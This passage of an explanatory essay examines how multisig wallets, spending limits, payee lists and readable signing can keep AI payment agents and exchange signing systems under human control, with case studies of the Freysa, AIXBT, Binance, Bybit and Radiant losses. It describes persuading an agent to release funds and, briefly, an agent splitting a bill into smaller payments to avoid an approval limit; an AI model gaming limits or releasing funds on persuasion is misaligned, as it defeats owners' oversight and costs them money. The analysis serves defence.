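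However, the two old shares, 47 and 52, still combine to give 42. Boneh and colleagues point out that this is unavoidable if the public key stays the same, because anyone who obtains enough shares from a single period can sign forever. If two employees leave a company and each keeps a copy of their share, refreshing doesn't protect the money, and the company has to move it to a new key. With a Safe wallet, the remaining owners can remove the two who left, whose old keys then can't approve transactions, so the multisig seems clearly better for a company that expects its signers to change.

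### Splitting a key doesn't split the decision

A "2-of-3" threshold wallet doesn't necessarily require two people to agree, as Tacl, Koepp and colleagues (2026) explain in *ChainIT Transaction Truth*. A company may require two officers to approve a transfer while a different number of machines sign it. The officers may hold no shares of the key, and the machines have no authority to decide whether the company should pay. Fireblocks likewise tells customers that approvers don't need to hold a key share.

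A consumer wallet can split its key into shares and still let one customer make every decision. The Block's *MPC Wallet* (2026), a primer that Binance Wallet paid for, says that Binance Wallet needs two of three shares to sign, and that whether wallets of this kind require separate human approvals depends on the policy. Splitting the key protects the customer if they lose a phone or one share is stolen, but it doesn't by itself require a second person to review a transaction.

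A system can also split the decision properly but leave the signing key whole. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (Porechna, 2026) separates who approved from whether enough people did, and describes a common system in which one program determines both. Each officer signs an approval, and the program checks and counts the approvals, then signs the payment with a single master key. Anyone who takes over the program and its key can therefore pay without the officers' approval.

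A threshold wallet can have nearly the same weakness. Suppose three servers hold the shares, two officers must approve each payment, and an approval program tells the servers when to sign. A thief who breaks into one server gets only one share, which is useless by itself, but a thief who takes over the approval program can report two approvals that never happened, and the servers will produce a valid signature. An agent with permission to send commands directly to the servers could also get a valid signature without the officers' approval, and it wouldn't have to break into anything.

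One remedy is for every server to check the officers' approvals itself before contributing to a signature. In a design proposed by Tacl and colleagues, who work for the payments company ChainIT, each signing component recomputes the payment's hash and compares it with the one the officers approved. Porechna proposes giving each officer an ordinary signing key and a share of a second secret, so that stealing the required number of signing keys normally wouldn't suffice. Both proposals make approvals harder to forge, but neither helps if the officers approve the wrong thing.

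If each owner of a multisig is a different person with their own key, splitting the keys also splits approval, because an owner's signature is also that owner's approval. This is a good reason to choose a multisig for controlling an agent. Splitting the keys no longer guarantees separate human approvals when one person keeps two of the keys, or when some of the owners aren't people.

### Counting the human approvals

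Safe describes two ways of connecting an agent to a wallet with human owners. In the first, the agent is only a proposer. According to Safe's *Proposers*, a proposer can draft transactions, add them to the owners' queue, and submit those the owners have fully signed, but it can't sign them itself. Ledger's *Delegate Management* describes the same arrangement for bots. Sui's *Sagat*, a tool for managing multisigs on another blockchain, doesn't let outside proposers sign or submit transactions.

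Safe's *What is a delegate key?* says that the company keeps the list of proposers in its own database rather than in the contract. The contract doesn't count a proposer's signature, and no change to the database can alter that. Someone who tampered with the database could fill the queue with bogus proposals and might trick an owner into approving one, but couldn't approve any of them directly.

In the second arrangement, the agent is one of the owners. Safe recommends a 2-of-3, 3-of-5 or 5-of-7 wallet, with a threshold high enough that at least one human has to approve. Having more owners than the threshold requires keeps the wallet usable if someone loses a key. The agent's signature on its own proposal counts towards the threshold, so in maker-checker terms the maker's entry counts as one of the checks even though nobody has checked it yet.

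An m-of-n wallet therefore needs m human approvals if the agent is only a proposer and all the owners are human, but m − 1 if the agent is an owner and signs its own proposals. The table works this out for Safe's three sizes. To show why it matters, it also assumes that each human who sees a bad payment has a 10% chance of approving it, and takes an hour on average to answer any request. (These figures are invented, and the calculation treats the humans as independent and their response times as exponentially distributed.)

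| Wallet | Agent's role | Human approvals needed | Chance that a bad payment passes | Average wait for a good payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | Owner | 1 of 2 | 19% | 30 minutes |
| 2-of-3 | Proposer only | 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 50 minutes |
| 3-of-5 | Owner | 2 of 4 | 5.2% | 35 minutes |
| 3-of-5 | Proposer only | 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 47 minutes |
| 5-of-7 | Owner | 4 of 6 | 0.13% | 57 minutes |
| 5-of-7 | Proposer only | 5 of 7 | 0.02% | 66 minutes |

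In the first row, the 2-of-3 wallet with an agent as owner lets through 19% of bad payments, compared with 10% for a company with one human checker. The contract gives owners no way to vote against a payment. They can only decline to sign it, so the agent needs just one of the two humans to approve a bad payment by mistake. A company that picked 2-of-3 because it wanted two people to agree on every payment would get weaker protection than ordinary maker-checker. In practice the humans might talk to each other, which would help, or share the same blind spots, which would make the larger wallets much worse than they look here.

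The likely reason for making the agent an owner is speed, because payments then wait for one fewer human, and Safe says approvals can take minutes or hours. Adding more human signers also saves time, because the wallet can use whoever answers first. With the agent as an owner, moving from 2-of-3 to 3-of-5 adds only five minutes to the average wait and cuts the share of bad payments approved from 19% to about 5%. These averages are a poor guide when every signer is asleep.

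When several agents hold keys to a wallet, the number of human approvals a payment needs can fall to zero. Safe's *Multi-Agent Setup* describes a 2-of-4 wallet owned by two agents and two humans. One agent proposes and signs a payment, and the other signs and executes it. Safe presents payment without human approval as a feature, and some owners may well want it. A company that wants at least one human approval has to set the threshold above the number of agents that hold keys.

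Some wallets also weight the votes. Sui's documentation mentions a threshold of 5 out of a total weight of 6, shared between two addresses. Both have to approve if each has a weight of 3, but if the weights are 5 and 1, the address with 5 can pay alone. The only reliable way to find out how many humans a wallet requires is to list every combination of owners that reaches the threshold and find the one with the fewest humans.

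### Whether persuading the agent is enough

Safe claims that persuading the agent can't compromise the account, and the guarantee behind that claim is fairly strong. With a threshold of two or more signatures, the contract rejects a payment signed only by the agent, no matter how clever the attacker's text or how capable the agent. The guarantee can fail if the contract has a flaw or the agent can reach a human's key.

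The guarantee also depends on who set up the wallet. In Safe's sample code, the agent creates the account and adds the two humans as owners. The creator chooses the owners and the threshold, and can enable modules during setup. An agent that an attacker had persuaded could set any of these incorrectly. The humans have to check the settings before they put money in, which takes a few minutes because the settings are public on the blockchain.

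After that, it is up to the humans to recognise a bad proposal. A persuaded agent still decides what goes into their queue and can keep trying. In the 2-of-3 wallet from the table, where each bad payment has a 19% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five separate attempts passes is about 65% if nobody becomes suspicious. Limiting the agent to proposing would cut that to about 13%, and someone would probably notice before the fifth attempt.

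Safe's claim fails if one of the humans is dishonest. Suppose an employee who owns one of the three keys gives the agent a false invoice. The agent accepts it, then drafts and signs the payment, and the employee adds the second signature. The contract verifies two valid signatures and pays. By deceiving only the agent, the employee has taken the money alone, which dual control is supposed to prevent. If the agent could only propose payments and three humans held the keys, the employee would still need to deceive or recruit a colleague.

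## Payments that never reach a signer

Human owners can judge only the payments that reach them, and in most practical arrangements some don't. People take minutes or hours to answer, and many payments are too small or too urgent to wait. The owners therefore set limits in advance, and the agent pays within them without asking. An intruder who finds another way to get a valid signature can also bypass the owners. In October 2026, intruders took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in roughly this way.

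### Why companies exempt some payments

Suppose an agent researching a market pays one cent for each of 300 web pages. If a person who earns $30 an hour spends ten seconds approving each payment, each approval costs the company about eight cents, eight times the price of the page. Approving all 300 payments takes 50 minutes, and the agent waits at least that long.

Supplier bills can usually wait, so the argument for exempting some of them is that it reduces the checker's workload. Many companies have a few large bills and a lot of small ones. Suppose the smallest 80% of the 2,395 payments from Coupa's agent account for only 10% of the money (an invented split). A checker who reads only the largest 20% has 479 payments to review. At three minutes each, that takes about 24 hours instead of 120 and still covers 90% of the money.

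That seems like a good tradeoff for honest mistakes. It works less well against fraud, because the exempt payments would still total about $2 million, and a fraudster who learns the threshold will send bills below it.

Someone has still authorized the exempt payments, but as a class. When a finance officer lets an agent spend up to $100 at a time on web data, the decision covers payments that nobody has drafted yet. Safe's wallets allow this through an add-on module. The owners choose a token, an amount and how often the allowance resets, then approve the allowance once with the usual number of signatures. After that, the agent can spend it without further approval from them. Because the owners review the rule and not each payment, the rule will probably permit some payments that they would have refused if they had seen them.

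### What a spending limit actually limits

Suppose a company gives an agent a wallet containing $50,000 and a limit of $100 per payment. A thief who takes over the agent can empty the wallet without exceeding the limit. At one $100 payment every ten seconds, or $36,000 an hour, this takes 500 payments and about 83 minutes.

A cumulative limit caps the total over a period, such as $500 a day. The table compares several combinations for the same wallet, assuming that nobody notices the thief for three days and that the daily limit resets at midnight.

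| Limits on the agent | Most that one mistaken payment can cost | Most that a thief can take in three days |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| $100 per payment | $100 | $50,000 |
| $100 per payment, and the key expires after one hour | $100 | $36,000 |
| $500 per day | $500 | $2,000 |
| $100 per payment and $500 per day | $100 | $2,000 |
| $100 per payment and $500 per day, and the key expires after 24 hours | $100 | $1,000 |

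The per-payment limit protects well against a misplaced decimal point but barely protects against a thief, so an owner who worries about theft as well as such errors needs both limits.

With a limit of $500 a day, the thief can take $2,000 in three days instead of $1,500, because a 72-hour period can include parts of four calendar days. The thief can spend one day's allowance just before midnight and the next day's just after. If the limit is L per period of length T, and someone stops the agent after a time D, the loss is at most L × (D/T, rounded up, plus 1). A rolling limit, which counts everything the agent has spent in the previous 24 hours, would reduce the $2,000 loss to $1,500, but the wallet would have to record the time of each recent payment.

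The formula also shows that the protection a limit gives depends on how closely someone monitors the account. If nobody checks it for 30 days, the thief can take $15,500 at $500 a day. This may even be easier to miss than a single large theft that empties the wallet, because the wallet keeps working.

The simplest cumulative limit is the wallet's balance. A company that puts only $500 in the agent's wallet can't lose more than $500 from it, and needs no extra software to enforce this. The protection disappears if another program refills the wallet whenever it runs low. With automatic refills and only the $100 limit, the thief in the example could take about $2.6 million in three days.

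An agent can also defeat a limit without a thief. If payments above $5,000 need the finance officer's approval, an agent trained to pay bills quickly might learn to pay the $18,400 bill as four payments of $4,600. Employees split purchases for the same reason, and auditors look for it. Applying the limit to the total per invoice or per supplier would catch this. A company with several agents should also set a combined limit, because ten agents with $500 a day each can spend $5,000 a day between them.

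On a blockchain, a contract can easily limit an agent to 100 dollar-backed tokens, but it needs a reliable price to apply a $100 limit to anything else. The tokens that Lobstar Wilde gave away sold for less than a tenth of their paper value, so the size of that mistake depends on which price one uses. Owners can avoid the problem by setting the limit to zero for any token they haven't listed.

### Payee lists, virtual cards and expiring keys

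An approved-payee list restricts whom the agent can pay. A thief who controls the agent can't send money to their own account. They can still overpay the company's electricity supplier, but that is usually reversible. The list suits a company that pays the same forty suppliers every month, but not a shopping agent, whose job includes finding sellers the owner has never heard of.

Some entries on a list of approved payees cover far more recipients than they appear to. Approving an online marketplace, for example, approves everyone who sells there. The problem is worse for token payments on a blockchain, because their nominal destination is the token's contract. If the software checks only that destination against the list, approving the contract lets the agent send the token to anyone. The software has to decode the payment's instructions and check the recipient inside them.

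The list also has to change when a supplier changes banks, and a fraudster who gets a false account onto it can collect several payments before anyone complains. Adding a payee therefore deserves at least as much checking as a large payment, including a call-back to the supplier. If the agent can edit the list, the list does not protect against a thief who controls the agent.

Virtual cards combine several of these limits. A company might give an agent a card number that works only at one airline, for no more than $300, until tomorrow evening. The card issuer declines any other charge, regardless of what the agent has read or been persuaded of. But the agent could still use the card to buy a ticket for the wrong weekend.

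Time-limited keys, often called session keys, are the closest equivalent on a blockchain. The owner's main key authorizes a temporary key, which the wallet stops accepting after an hour or a day. A stolen key is worthless once it expires, but a fast thief can still take $36,000 in an hour, as the table shows. Expiry also has to cover anything the agent set up with the key, such as permission for another program to spend, which may otherwise outlast the key.

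### Agents that held the money themselves

A few developers have given agents a wallet without any such limits, and some of the results are public.

Freysa was a game that ran in November 2024. Its developers instructed an agent never to release a pot of prize money, and players paid a rising fee for each message in which they tried to persuade it to release the money. The agent refused the first 481 messages and gave in to the 482nd, whose sender won about $47,000. Players were supposed to be able to win, so this wasn't theft. The agent refused about 99.8% of the attempts, which would look excellent in most tests, but a single success emptied the pot. If a person had held a required second key, the successful message would have produced only a proposal.

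AIXBT, an agent that posts commentary on cryptocurrency markets, lost 55.5 ether in March 2025, worth about $106,000 at the time. According to its developer, an intruder got into the dashboard that operators used to control the agent and queued messages telling it to send the money, without tricking the language model. Making the agent harder to persuade would probably not have helped much, because an agent is supposed to follow its operators and these messages came through the operators' channel. The agent could send the money without any approval from outside the dashboard.

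Lobstar Wilde gave its tokens away by accident, without any clever persuasion or a break-in. Even a generous per-payment limit on that token would have stopped the transfer. Freysa's developers would have needed a limit on total payments, because their players could keep trying.

The losses were small by the standards of cryptocurrency theft, mainly because the owners had put little in the wallets. Each of the three agents could move its wallet's contents alone, so nobody else had a chance to refuse. The Binance theft is more worrying for a company that thinks it has separated proposal from authorization, because it succeeded even though Binance had a withdrawal process and had split at least one important key.

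### Binance, 29 October 2026

An exchange holds cryptocurrency for its customers, who can ask to withdraw it at any hour. People can't sign every withdrawal by hand, so exchanges keep part of the money in internet-connected "hot" wallets and let software handle most requests. One part of the software checks that a withdrawal is legitimate, and another, the signing service, produces the signature that the blockchain will accept.

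Binance (2026) says in its initial report that the attacker got into an internal signing service and used it to start transactions "outside the normal withdrawal process". Between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC, five hot wallets sent 233.46 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, to the attacker. More money left on two other networks. Binance then received an internal alert about large transfers and began investigating. By its account, 18,270 bitcoin were lost after that alert.

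The signatures were valid, so the blockchains accepted them. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published a few hours after the theft, reports no evidence that any private key had leaked. The attacker didn't need a key because the service with access to the keys signed the transactions.

Binance hasn't published exactly what its signing service checked. But the service signed transactions that had never been through the withdrawal process, so either it didn't require proof that the process had approved them or it accepted false proof. Any limits on amounts or recipients that Binance enforced only in the withdrawal process wouldn't have applied to these transactions. Binance is now reviewing its "signing policy coverage", which suggests that its signing rules were incomplete.

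According to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026; the headline figure is in Singapore dollars), the break-in began in June, when an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the hackers had learned who worked on the wallets. In September they compromised a second engineer's computer through a fake job interview.

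Working from the second engineer's computer, the attacker used an internal AI tool on 20 October to take control of the computers of two employees who worked on the wallets. This helped the attacker get closer to the signing service. The transfers happened nine days later, and neither Binance nor the news coverage reports that the tool drafted, approved or signed any of them, so it would be wrong to describe the theft as an AI agent sending away $6.3 billion. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* reports a security expert's view that Binance's own AI tools became part of the hack. That fits Binance's account, although a tool that gives access to colleagues' computers would be dangerous in an intruder's hands even without AI.

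Between 17:15 and 19:56 on the day of the theft, shortly before the first transfer, the attacker worked from one wallet engineer's computer with credentials stolen from the other. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that those credentials let the attacker install a program on Binance's systems, and that this program launched the attack. Apparently no second employee had to approve the installation. Banks apply maker-checker to payments, but here it would have been more useful to apply it to the installation of software that could reach the signing service.

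#### Why stopping withdrawals didn't stop the theft

After the first transfers, the attacker had the signing service sign delegations that gave a smart contract under the attacker's control partial power over a Binance hot wallet. The delegations used EIP-7702, an Ethereum mechanism that lets an account delegate some of its powers to a smart contract. Stopping further payments through the signing service would not revoke these delegations.

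Binance suspended withdrawals, but the delegations were already on the blockchain and didn't depend on Binance's systems. Binance had to sign new transactions to revoke them. The wallet used multi-party computation, the technique behind threshold signatures, so no one at Binance had a single key that could sign the revocation immediately. Staff had to work out a special procedure, which took additional time. The last unauthorized transfer, of 2,961.9 ether, went through at 23:56, and Binance cleared the delegation at 00:10, about four hours after the theft began.

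Splitting the key may well have served its purpose, since nobody seems to have stolen it. But it didn't control who could request a signature, and it slowed the people trying to shut the attacker out. Companies that split their keys should probably prepare and rehearse an emergency revocation.

A spending limit that adds up payments would also miss the delegations. A delegation has no amount, so it would count as zero, even though it can lead to the loss of everything in the account. The signing rules need to treat grants of power separately and refuse them by default.

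A limit could have reduced the loss if the machines holding the key shares had enforced it themselves. Suppose they had refused all delegations and capped the total leaving the hot wallets at a hypothetical $100 million an hour, resetting on the hour. Between 20:05 and 00:10, the attacker could have taken at most $500 million, which is still huge but less than a tenth of the actual theft. However, customers sometimes rush to withdraw for good reasons, and an exchange that makes them wait during a panic may make the panic worse. Binance would have to set the cap high enough for a surge in withdrawals or allow people to raise it quickly, in which case the attacker would try to get it raised.

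Binance estimated the total affected at about $6.34 billion. By 3 November, it and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45%. SecurityWeek's *FBI Says US Seized $1.2 Billion Worth of Cryptocurrency Stolen From Binance* (2026) covers a later US seizure, some of which may overlap with the money already frozen. The FBI blames North Korea, which denies it. Binance says it will cover the whole loss, so customers shouldn't lose money. The recoveries are unusually large for a blockchain theft, and they depended on other companies being willing and able to freeze the funds.

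### Was Bitget the same?

Five weeks earlier, on 24 September, another exchange, Bitget, lost about $387.5 million. *Bitget Restarts Bitcoin Withdrawals Following $387.5m Wallet Breach* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the money came from its hot wallets and its "warm" wallets, a middle category between hot wallets and those kept offline. Bitget's chief executive, Gracy Chen, said that the attackers hadn't stolen any private keys. The company suspects that North Korean attackers exploited a backend system that processes wallet transactions, so that fraudulent withdrawals appeared legitimate, according to *North Korea accused of plundering Bitget for $387 million* (Grigera Naón, 2026).

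In both thefts, the keys were apparently not stolen and the company's own systems released the money, so better protection of the keys would probably have changed little.

The Binance and Bitget cases may differ in how the false transactions got through. At Binance, the attacker bypassed the withdrawal process. At Bitget, by Chen's description, the withdrawals passed as genuine, which sounds more like deceiving a check than avoiding it. If that check was only another program, no person had the chance to object, and the case is close to Binance's. If a person reviewed and approved the withdrawals, the case is closer to a finance officer approving a convincing false invoice.

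### Deceived signers and signers nobody asked

After a theft, it is useful to find out whether any signer saw the payment before it was sent, because that determines which repairs are worth paying for.

At Bybit in 2025, the signers saw a description that didn't match what they were signing. A clearer and more trustworthy display could have helped, as could a signer checking the details on a separate device. The three employees in the Revlon case also saw the payment but misunderstood what their software would do with it. In both cases, someone could have refused, and the fix is to make that chance to refuse more useful.

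More careful reviewers and better screens would not have stopped the Binance attack, because employees were never shown the attacker's transactions. Similarly, in the Bangladesh Bank theft, hackers sent payment orders that nobody at the bank had authorized. Adding approvers slows legitimate payments without stopping attackers who bypass the approval process.

The fix in these cases is to make it impossible to get a signature without the approval. A multisig with only human owners does this automatically. A signing service does so only if someone builds in a check of the approvals and makes sure that the same intruder can't remove it.

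Payments under a spending limit are a milder case. The signer doesn't approve each one, but has agreed to the limit and knows roughly how much is at risk. Binance's management, by contrast, presumably never decided that $6.3 billion could leave without approval. A company can look for such unintended exemptions by listing every login, program and key that can cause a valid signature, then checking which approvals each one needs.

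For a company with AI agents, the list should include what its agents can do outside the payment system. An agent that is only allowed to propose payments could also have permission to install software or run commands on employees' computers, because it helps the engineers with unrelated work. Its payment permissions would look safe, but if it can reach the signing service through those other permissions, the agent, or anyone who takes it over, may be able to get a payment signed without proposing it to anyone.

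## What the signer is shown

A signer who reviews a payment usually judges it by what appears on a screen. In February 2025, three executives at the exchange Bybit approved a transaction that cost the company about $1.46 billion, because their screen showed a routine transfer. Their wallet required several people to approve, but that did not prevent the loss.

### From raw data to a sentence

Suppose the agent has drafted the $18,400 payment in dollar-backed tokens. The instructions to the token's contract are a string of 136 characters. The first eight, a9059cbb, select the contract's "transfer" function, the next 64 contain the supplier's address, and the last 64 contain the amount. This token, like many backed by dollars, counts in millionths of a dollar, so the amount is 18,400,000,000, which appears in hexadecimal (base 16) as a row of zeros followed by 448b9b800.

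Few people can read that, so software translates it into a sentence like "Send $18,400 to Northside Supplies". But some of that information isn't in the transaction. The software has to look up how many decimal places the token uses, and if it wrongly assumed two, it would display the same payment as $184 million. The supplier's name comes from an address book, and anyone who can edit it can put a trusted name on a thief's address without changing the transaction.

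Several parties can affect what the signer finally reads:

| Link in the chain | What it contributes | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The transaction, and often a note explaining it | The agent or employee who drafted it |
| Wallet website | A readable version of the transaction, and the data to sign | The wallet company, or an intruder in its systems |
| Signer's computer | The screen, and the connection to the signing device | The signer, or whoever has infected the computer |
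| Hardware device | A small separate screen, and the signature | The device's maker |

The blockchain software company Curvegrid (2025) describes hardware devices as special-purpose gadgets that store private keys, receive unsigned transactions, ask the user to approve them and send back the signed result. Because the device has its own screen, a virus on the computer normally can't change what the screen shows. But the transaction reaches the device through the computer. If the computer displays one transaction and sends another, the signer can notice only by reading the device's screen. Many devices have displayed contract transactions as raw fields or a bare hash, and approving a transaction displayed that way is called blind signing.

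*Clear Signing*, an Ethereum Foundation announcement (Bruikman, 2026), gives the goal as "What You See Is What You Sign". To meet it, software has to build the displayed text from the same data the signature will cover, include everything that would change the signer's mind, and run somewhere the attacker can't reach.

Blind signing costs individuals money too. Some signatures give another party permission to take tokens later, and thieves present them as harmless login requests. The research firm Four Pillars cites a count of 106,106 people who lost a total of about $83.85 million in 2025 to phishing sites that drain wallets, an average of roughly $790 each. In the 11 cases with losses above $1 million, signatures granting such permission accounted for 38% of the money lost.

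### Bybit, 21 February 2025

Exchanges keep much of their customers' money in "cold" wallets, whose keys stay offline, and use them to top up their hot wallets. Bybit kept its ether in a cold multisig wallet built on Safe's contract. On the day of the theft, Bybit (2025) said the transaction was part of a scheduled transfer from this wallet to a hot one.

Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives had to approve the transfer, according to the New York Times account in Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025). Safe's website displayed the transfer they were expecting, but the transaction that reached their hardware devices would replace the program controlling the wallet with one the attackers had written. All three executives signed it. The signatures were valid, so the contract accepted them, and the attackers could then empty the wallet without further approval. About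 half an hour later, Bybit's chief financial officer phoned Zhou to tell him that all the ether was gone.

The executives had approved a change in control of the wallet rather than a payment, and a Safe wallet requires the same number of signatures for both. The security firm Trail of Bits says in *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) that the most important alteration was to the transaction's operation field, one of the ten fields that go into the hash. With the field's normal setting, the wallet sends instructions to another contract. With the other setting, the wallet runs another contract's code as its own, and that code can rewrite the wallet. A simple transfer doesn't need the second setting, so this field alone was enough reason to refuse to sign.

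The attackers took more than 400,000 ether, and the FBI blamed North Korea. When Communications of the ACM published *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, investigators had recovered or frozen about $40 million, less than 3% of the loss, compared with 45% in the first days after the Binance theft. Bybit stayed open by drawing on its reserves and borrowing, including 40,000 ether from Bitget. Zhou said the exchange processed all withdrawal requests within 12 hours.

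#### Whose fault was it?

Within hours, Bybit pointed to Safe's website as the source of the attack. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* reports that Sygnia, a security firm that then investigated for Bybit, found that the attackers had apparently taken over a Safe developer's computer and planted code targeting Bybit's signers. Bybit said its own systems were secure.

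Safe agreed that the attackers had got in through a developer's computer. But its statement (Safe Ecosystem Foundation, 2025) stressed that outside researchers had found no vulnerabilities in its contracts or in the source code of its website and services. That may well be true, but it wouldn't have helped Bybit, because the signers used the page that Safe's servers delivered that day, which the attackers had changed. A customer could have reviewed all of Safe's published code and still received the false page.

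According to TokenPost, a source speaking to the news site CoinDesk accused Bybit's executives of signing blind and argued that the company could have prevented the theft. Blockworks' *Profiting from disaster* reports that Zhou, the last to sign, admitted he hadn't fully checked the transaction on his Ledger device. According to heise online's *Biggest theft in history*, Zhou also told the New York Times that Bybit should have moved to a better system than Safe.

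It isn't clear how much he could have learned by checking the device carefully. Trail of Bits says the transaction data was too complex for people to verify. GridPlus, which sells a competing device, says the team had no chance of detecting the mismatch with the tools it was using. If the devices displayed the separate fields, a signer who knew what the operation field meant could have refused, but if they displayed only a hash, an untrained person could not have interpreted it.

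Safe and Bybit seem to share the blame. Safe let one developer's compromised computer change what its customers saw. Bybit trusted about $1.5 billion to a single website it didn't control and had no independent way to check what its executives were signing. Ledger executive Charles Guillemet called Bybit's set-up unacceptable, but Ledger has said less about its own part, although its device was the last place where anyone could have noticed the problem.

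Safe rebuilt its infrastructure, replaced all its credentials and brought the website back in stages. It also promised to lead an industry effort to make transactions easier to verify.

### Radiant Capital and WazirX

Radiant Capital, a cryptocurrency lending project, lost about $50 million even though it did some of the checking that might have saved Bybit's executives. On 16 October 2024, attackers obtained valid signatures from three of Radiant's eleven signers and used them to transfer ownership of its lending pools to themselves.

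Radiant's team said it had followed its usual procedures, which included simulating the transactions with a service called Tenderly and verifying the data to be signed, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Radiant Capital Shares Update After Sophisticated Cyberattack Leading to $50M in Losses*. The checks showed "no obvious discrepancies". The attackers had infected several developers' computers, which displayed harmless transactions while sending different ones to the hardware devices. Four Pillars adds that the Ledger devices couldn't interpret Safe's transactions, so signers could read the transactions only on the infected computers.

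At Bybit, the website displayed false information, so even a signer with a clean computer would have seen the wrong transaction. At Radiant, the signers' computers were compromised. A simulation tests only the transaction it is given, and Radiant's signers apparently simulated harmless transactions. Their several checks all relied on the same few computers.

Radiant's signers also missed a possible warning when transactions failed and they were asked to sign again. According to the security firm Halborn, this didn't seem strange because transactions sometimes failed for ordinary reasons. A team can guard against this by stopping after an unexplained failure and checking from another computer before anyone signs a replacement.

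Having more signers makes it easier to find three who are awake, but Halborn points out that eleven signers also gave the attackers eleven possible targets. If each signer's computer independently had a 10% chance of infection (an invented figure), the chance that at least three were infected would be about 0.9% with five signers and 9% with eleven.

The Indian exchange WazirX lost about $230 million in July 2024. CoinDesk's *Bybit and Safe Custody Are at Odds on Who's to Blame* (2025) notes that WazirX and Liminal Custody blamed each other, much as Bybit and Safe did. Ledger's *Learning From The Bybit/Safe Attack* (2025) groups the WazirX, Radiant and Bybit thefts because the attackers took money from multisig wallets without stealing the private keys.

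### Making the device readable

The Ethereum standard EIP-712 splits the data to be signed into labelled fields. This is better than one long string, but a signer still has to know what "operation: 1" means. A newer standard, ERC-7730, adds an explanation of what such fields mean. Ledger proposed it in February 2024, and the Ethereum Foundation took over its public registry in 2026.

The developers of a service write a file called a descriptor, which has three parts. The first identifies the contract and blockchain it covers. The second gives background, such as the project's name. The third describes how to display each function, including which fields to show and how to format the numbers. When the signer receives a transaction for that contract, the wallet finds the descriptor and fills in the values from the transaction. The signer then sees a description such as "Swap 1,000 USDC for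 at least 0.42 WETH on Uniswap V3", an example from Four Pillars in which USDC is a dollar-backed token, WETH is a tradable form of ether and Uniswap is an exchange that runs on smart contracts. The descriptor is separate from the contract, so it can cover contracts that are years old.

A false descriptor would produce a false sentence. Anyone can submit a descriptor to the registry, and Sourcify's *Introduction to ERC-7730* warns that inclusion doesn't make it safe or approved. Under a companion standard, ERC-8176, auditors can sign statements that a descriptor is accurate, though Four Pillars notes that nobody pays them specifically to do this. Each wallet decides which auditors to trust, so two signers with different wallets may see different descriptions of the same transaction. This could be confusing but might also alert them to a problem.

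ERC-7730 would not have prevented the Bybit theft on its own, according to Four Pillars, because a compromised website can display false text even when an accurate descriptor exists. Four Pillars thinks the signers could have stopped the theft if their hardware devices had shown that the transaction would replace the wallet's logic and they had read that message.

That seems a little optimistic. *Add clear signing to your protocol with ERC-7730* explains that a descriptor covers a particular contract, and nobody would have written an honest one for the attackers' contract, which was three days old. A descriptor for Safe's own contract could have exposed the odd operation setting, but the device would probably have displayed the rest as an unknown instruction to an unknown contract. That display would still be a good reason to refuse a routine transfer, as long as the signer's routine transfers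 are normally readable. If half of a company's legitimate transactions are unreadable, its signers will get used to approving them.

So coverage matters a lot, and it was still low in 2026. By 7 May, 44 protocols (services built from smart contracts) had registered 346 descriptors. They included some of the most heavily used, such as Uniswap, the lending service Aave and Safe itself, so the share of transactions covered may be much higher than the share of contracts. WalletConnect, which helped develop the standard, wrote that the Ethereum Foundation had removed every structural barrier to adoption. But developers still have to write the descriptors and update them whenever their contracts change, and most of the benefit goes to other people.

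Device makers can push developers to make contract calls readable. Ledger tells developers in *Clear sign your Earn smart contracts* that it will reject an investment app for its wallet if even one contract call is unreadable. By October, Ledger was advertising readable signing for deposits and loans on the lending service Morpho. Trezor, another device maker, had planned full support for readable signing by the middle of the year. Software wallets had no clear timetable in May. Readable text also gives less protection in a software wallet than on a separate device, because it appears on a computer that an attacker may control.

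#### When the device is wrong

The argument for hardware devices depends on the assumption that their screens are accurate. In the summer of 2026, researchers and manufacturers disclosed three flaws that made this assumption false.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65058* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, describes a flaw in three Trezor models. For some contract transactions, users confirmed only the first part of the data on the device, but the signature covered all of it. Trezor has fixed the flaw.

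Ledger disclosed the other two on 27 August. In one, a device could display a single operation from a very long list while the signature authorized the whole list (Ledger, 2026). In a test on a private copy of the network, the wallet executed 256 operations that the device had never displayed. Few contracts accept lists that long, so a thief would have had trouble using the flaw. An outside researcher reported it in March, and Ledger had a fix in early May. But a mid-August release left the fix out, and users couldn't install it until 25 August.

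The other flaw let some apps on Ledger devices display one set of details and sign another, according to a separate Ledger bulletin (2026). It existed for about a year. Ledger found it during its own review, has no evidence that anyone exploited it, and has fixed the shared code that caused it.

In its 2025 article on Bybit, Ledger claimed that a similar attack "would not be possible" with its product for companies. The 2026 flaws were in apps for its devices and may not have affected that product, but they make such a confident claim harder to accept. The device's screen is still better evidence than a website, since an attacker would need to compromise the website or computer and also find a flaw in the device. But if three signers own the same model, an attacker can use one flaw to deceive all three.

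### Checking somewhere else

A signer who doesn't trust the screen can check the transaction on a second machine, as long as that machine is clean and decodes the transaction with its own software. QuillAudits' *Multisig hack timeline*, from a company that sells multisig checks, says that decoding the data on a clean second device would have revealed the change of ownership at Radiant. Bruikman notes that the output of such checks is often accurate but hard to read without technical training, so a company may need an engineer available whenever its executives sign.

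The second machine must also decode the transaction that the hardware device is about to sign. Radiant's signers carefully checked one transaction and signed another. To prevent this, the engineer's machine computes the hash of the transaction it decoded, and the signer compares it with the hash on the hardware device. If the hashes match, the engineer has read exactly what the signer is about to approve.

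Comparing hashes does nothing if both come from the same source. GridPlus says that Bybit's signers would have gained nothing by checking the hash, because the compromised website could have supplied a matching one. The comparison also has to cover all 64 characters. People tend to check only the first four and the last four, but a computer can quickly find another transaction that matches those eight, after about 4.3 billion tries. Reading 64 characters aloud over the phone is tedious, but it takes about a minute, which is reasonable for a transfer of $1 billion.

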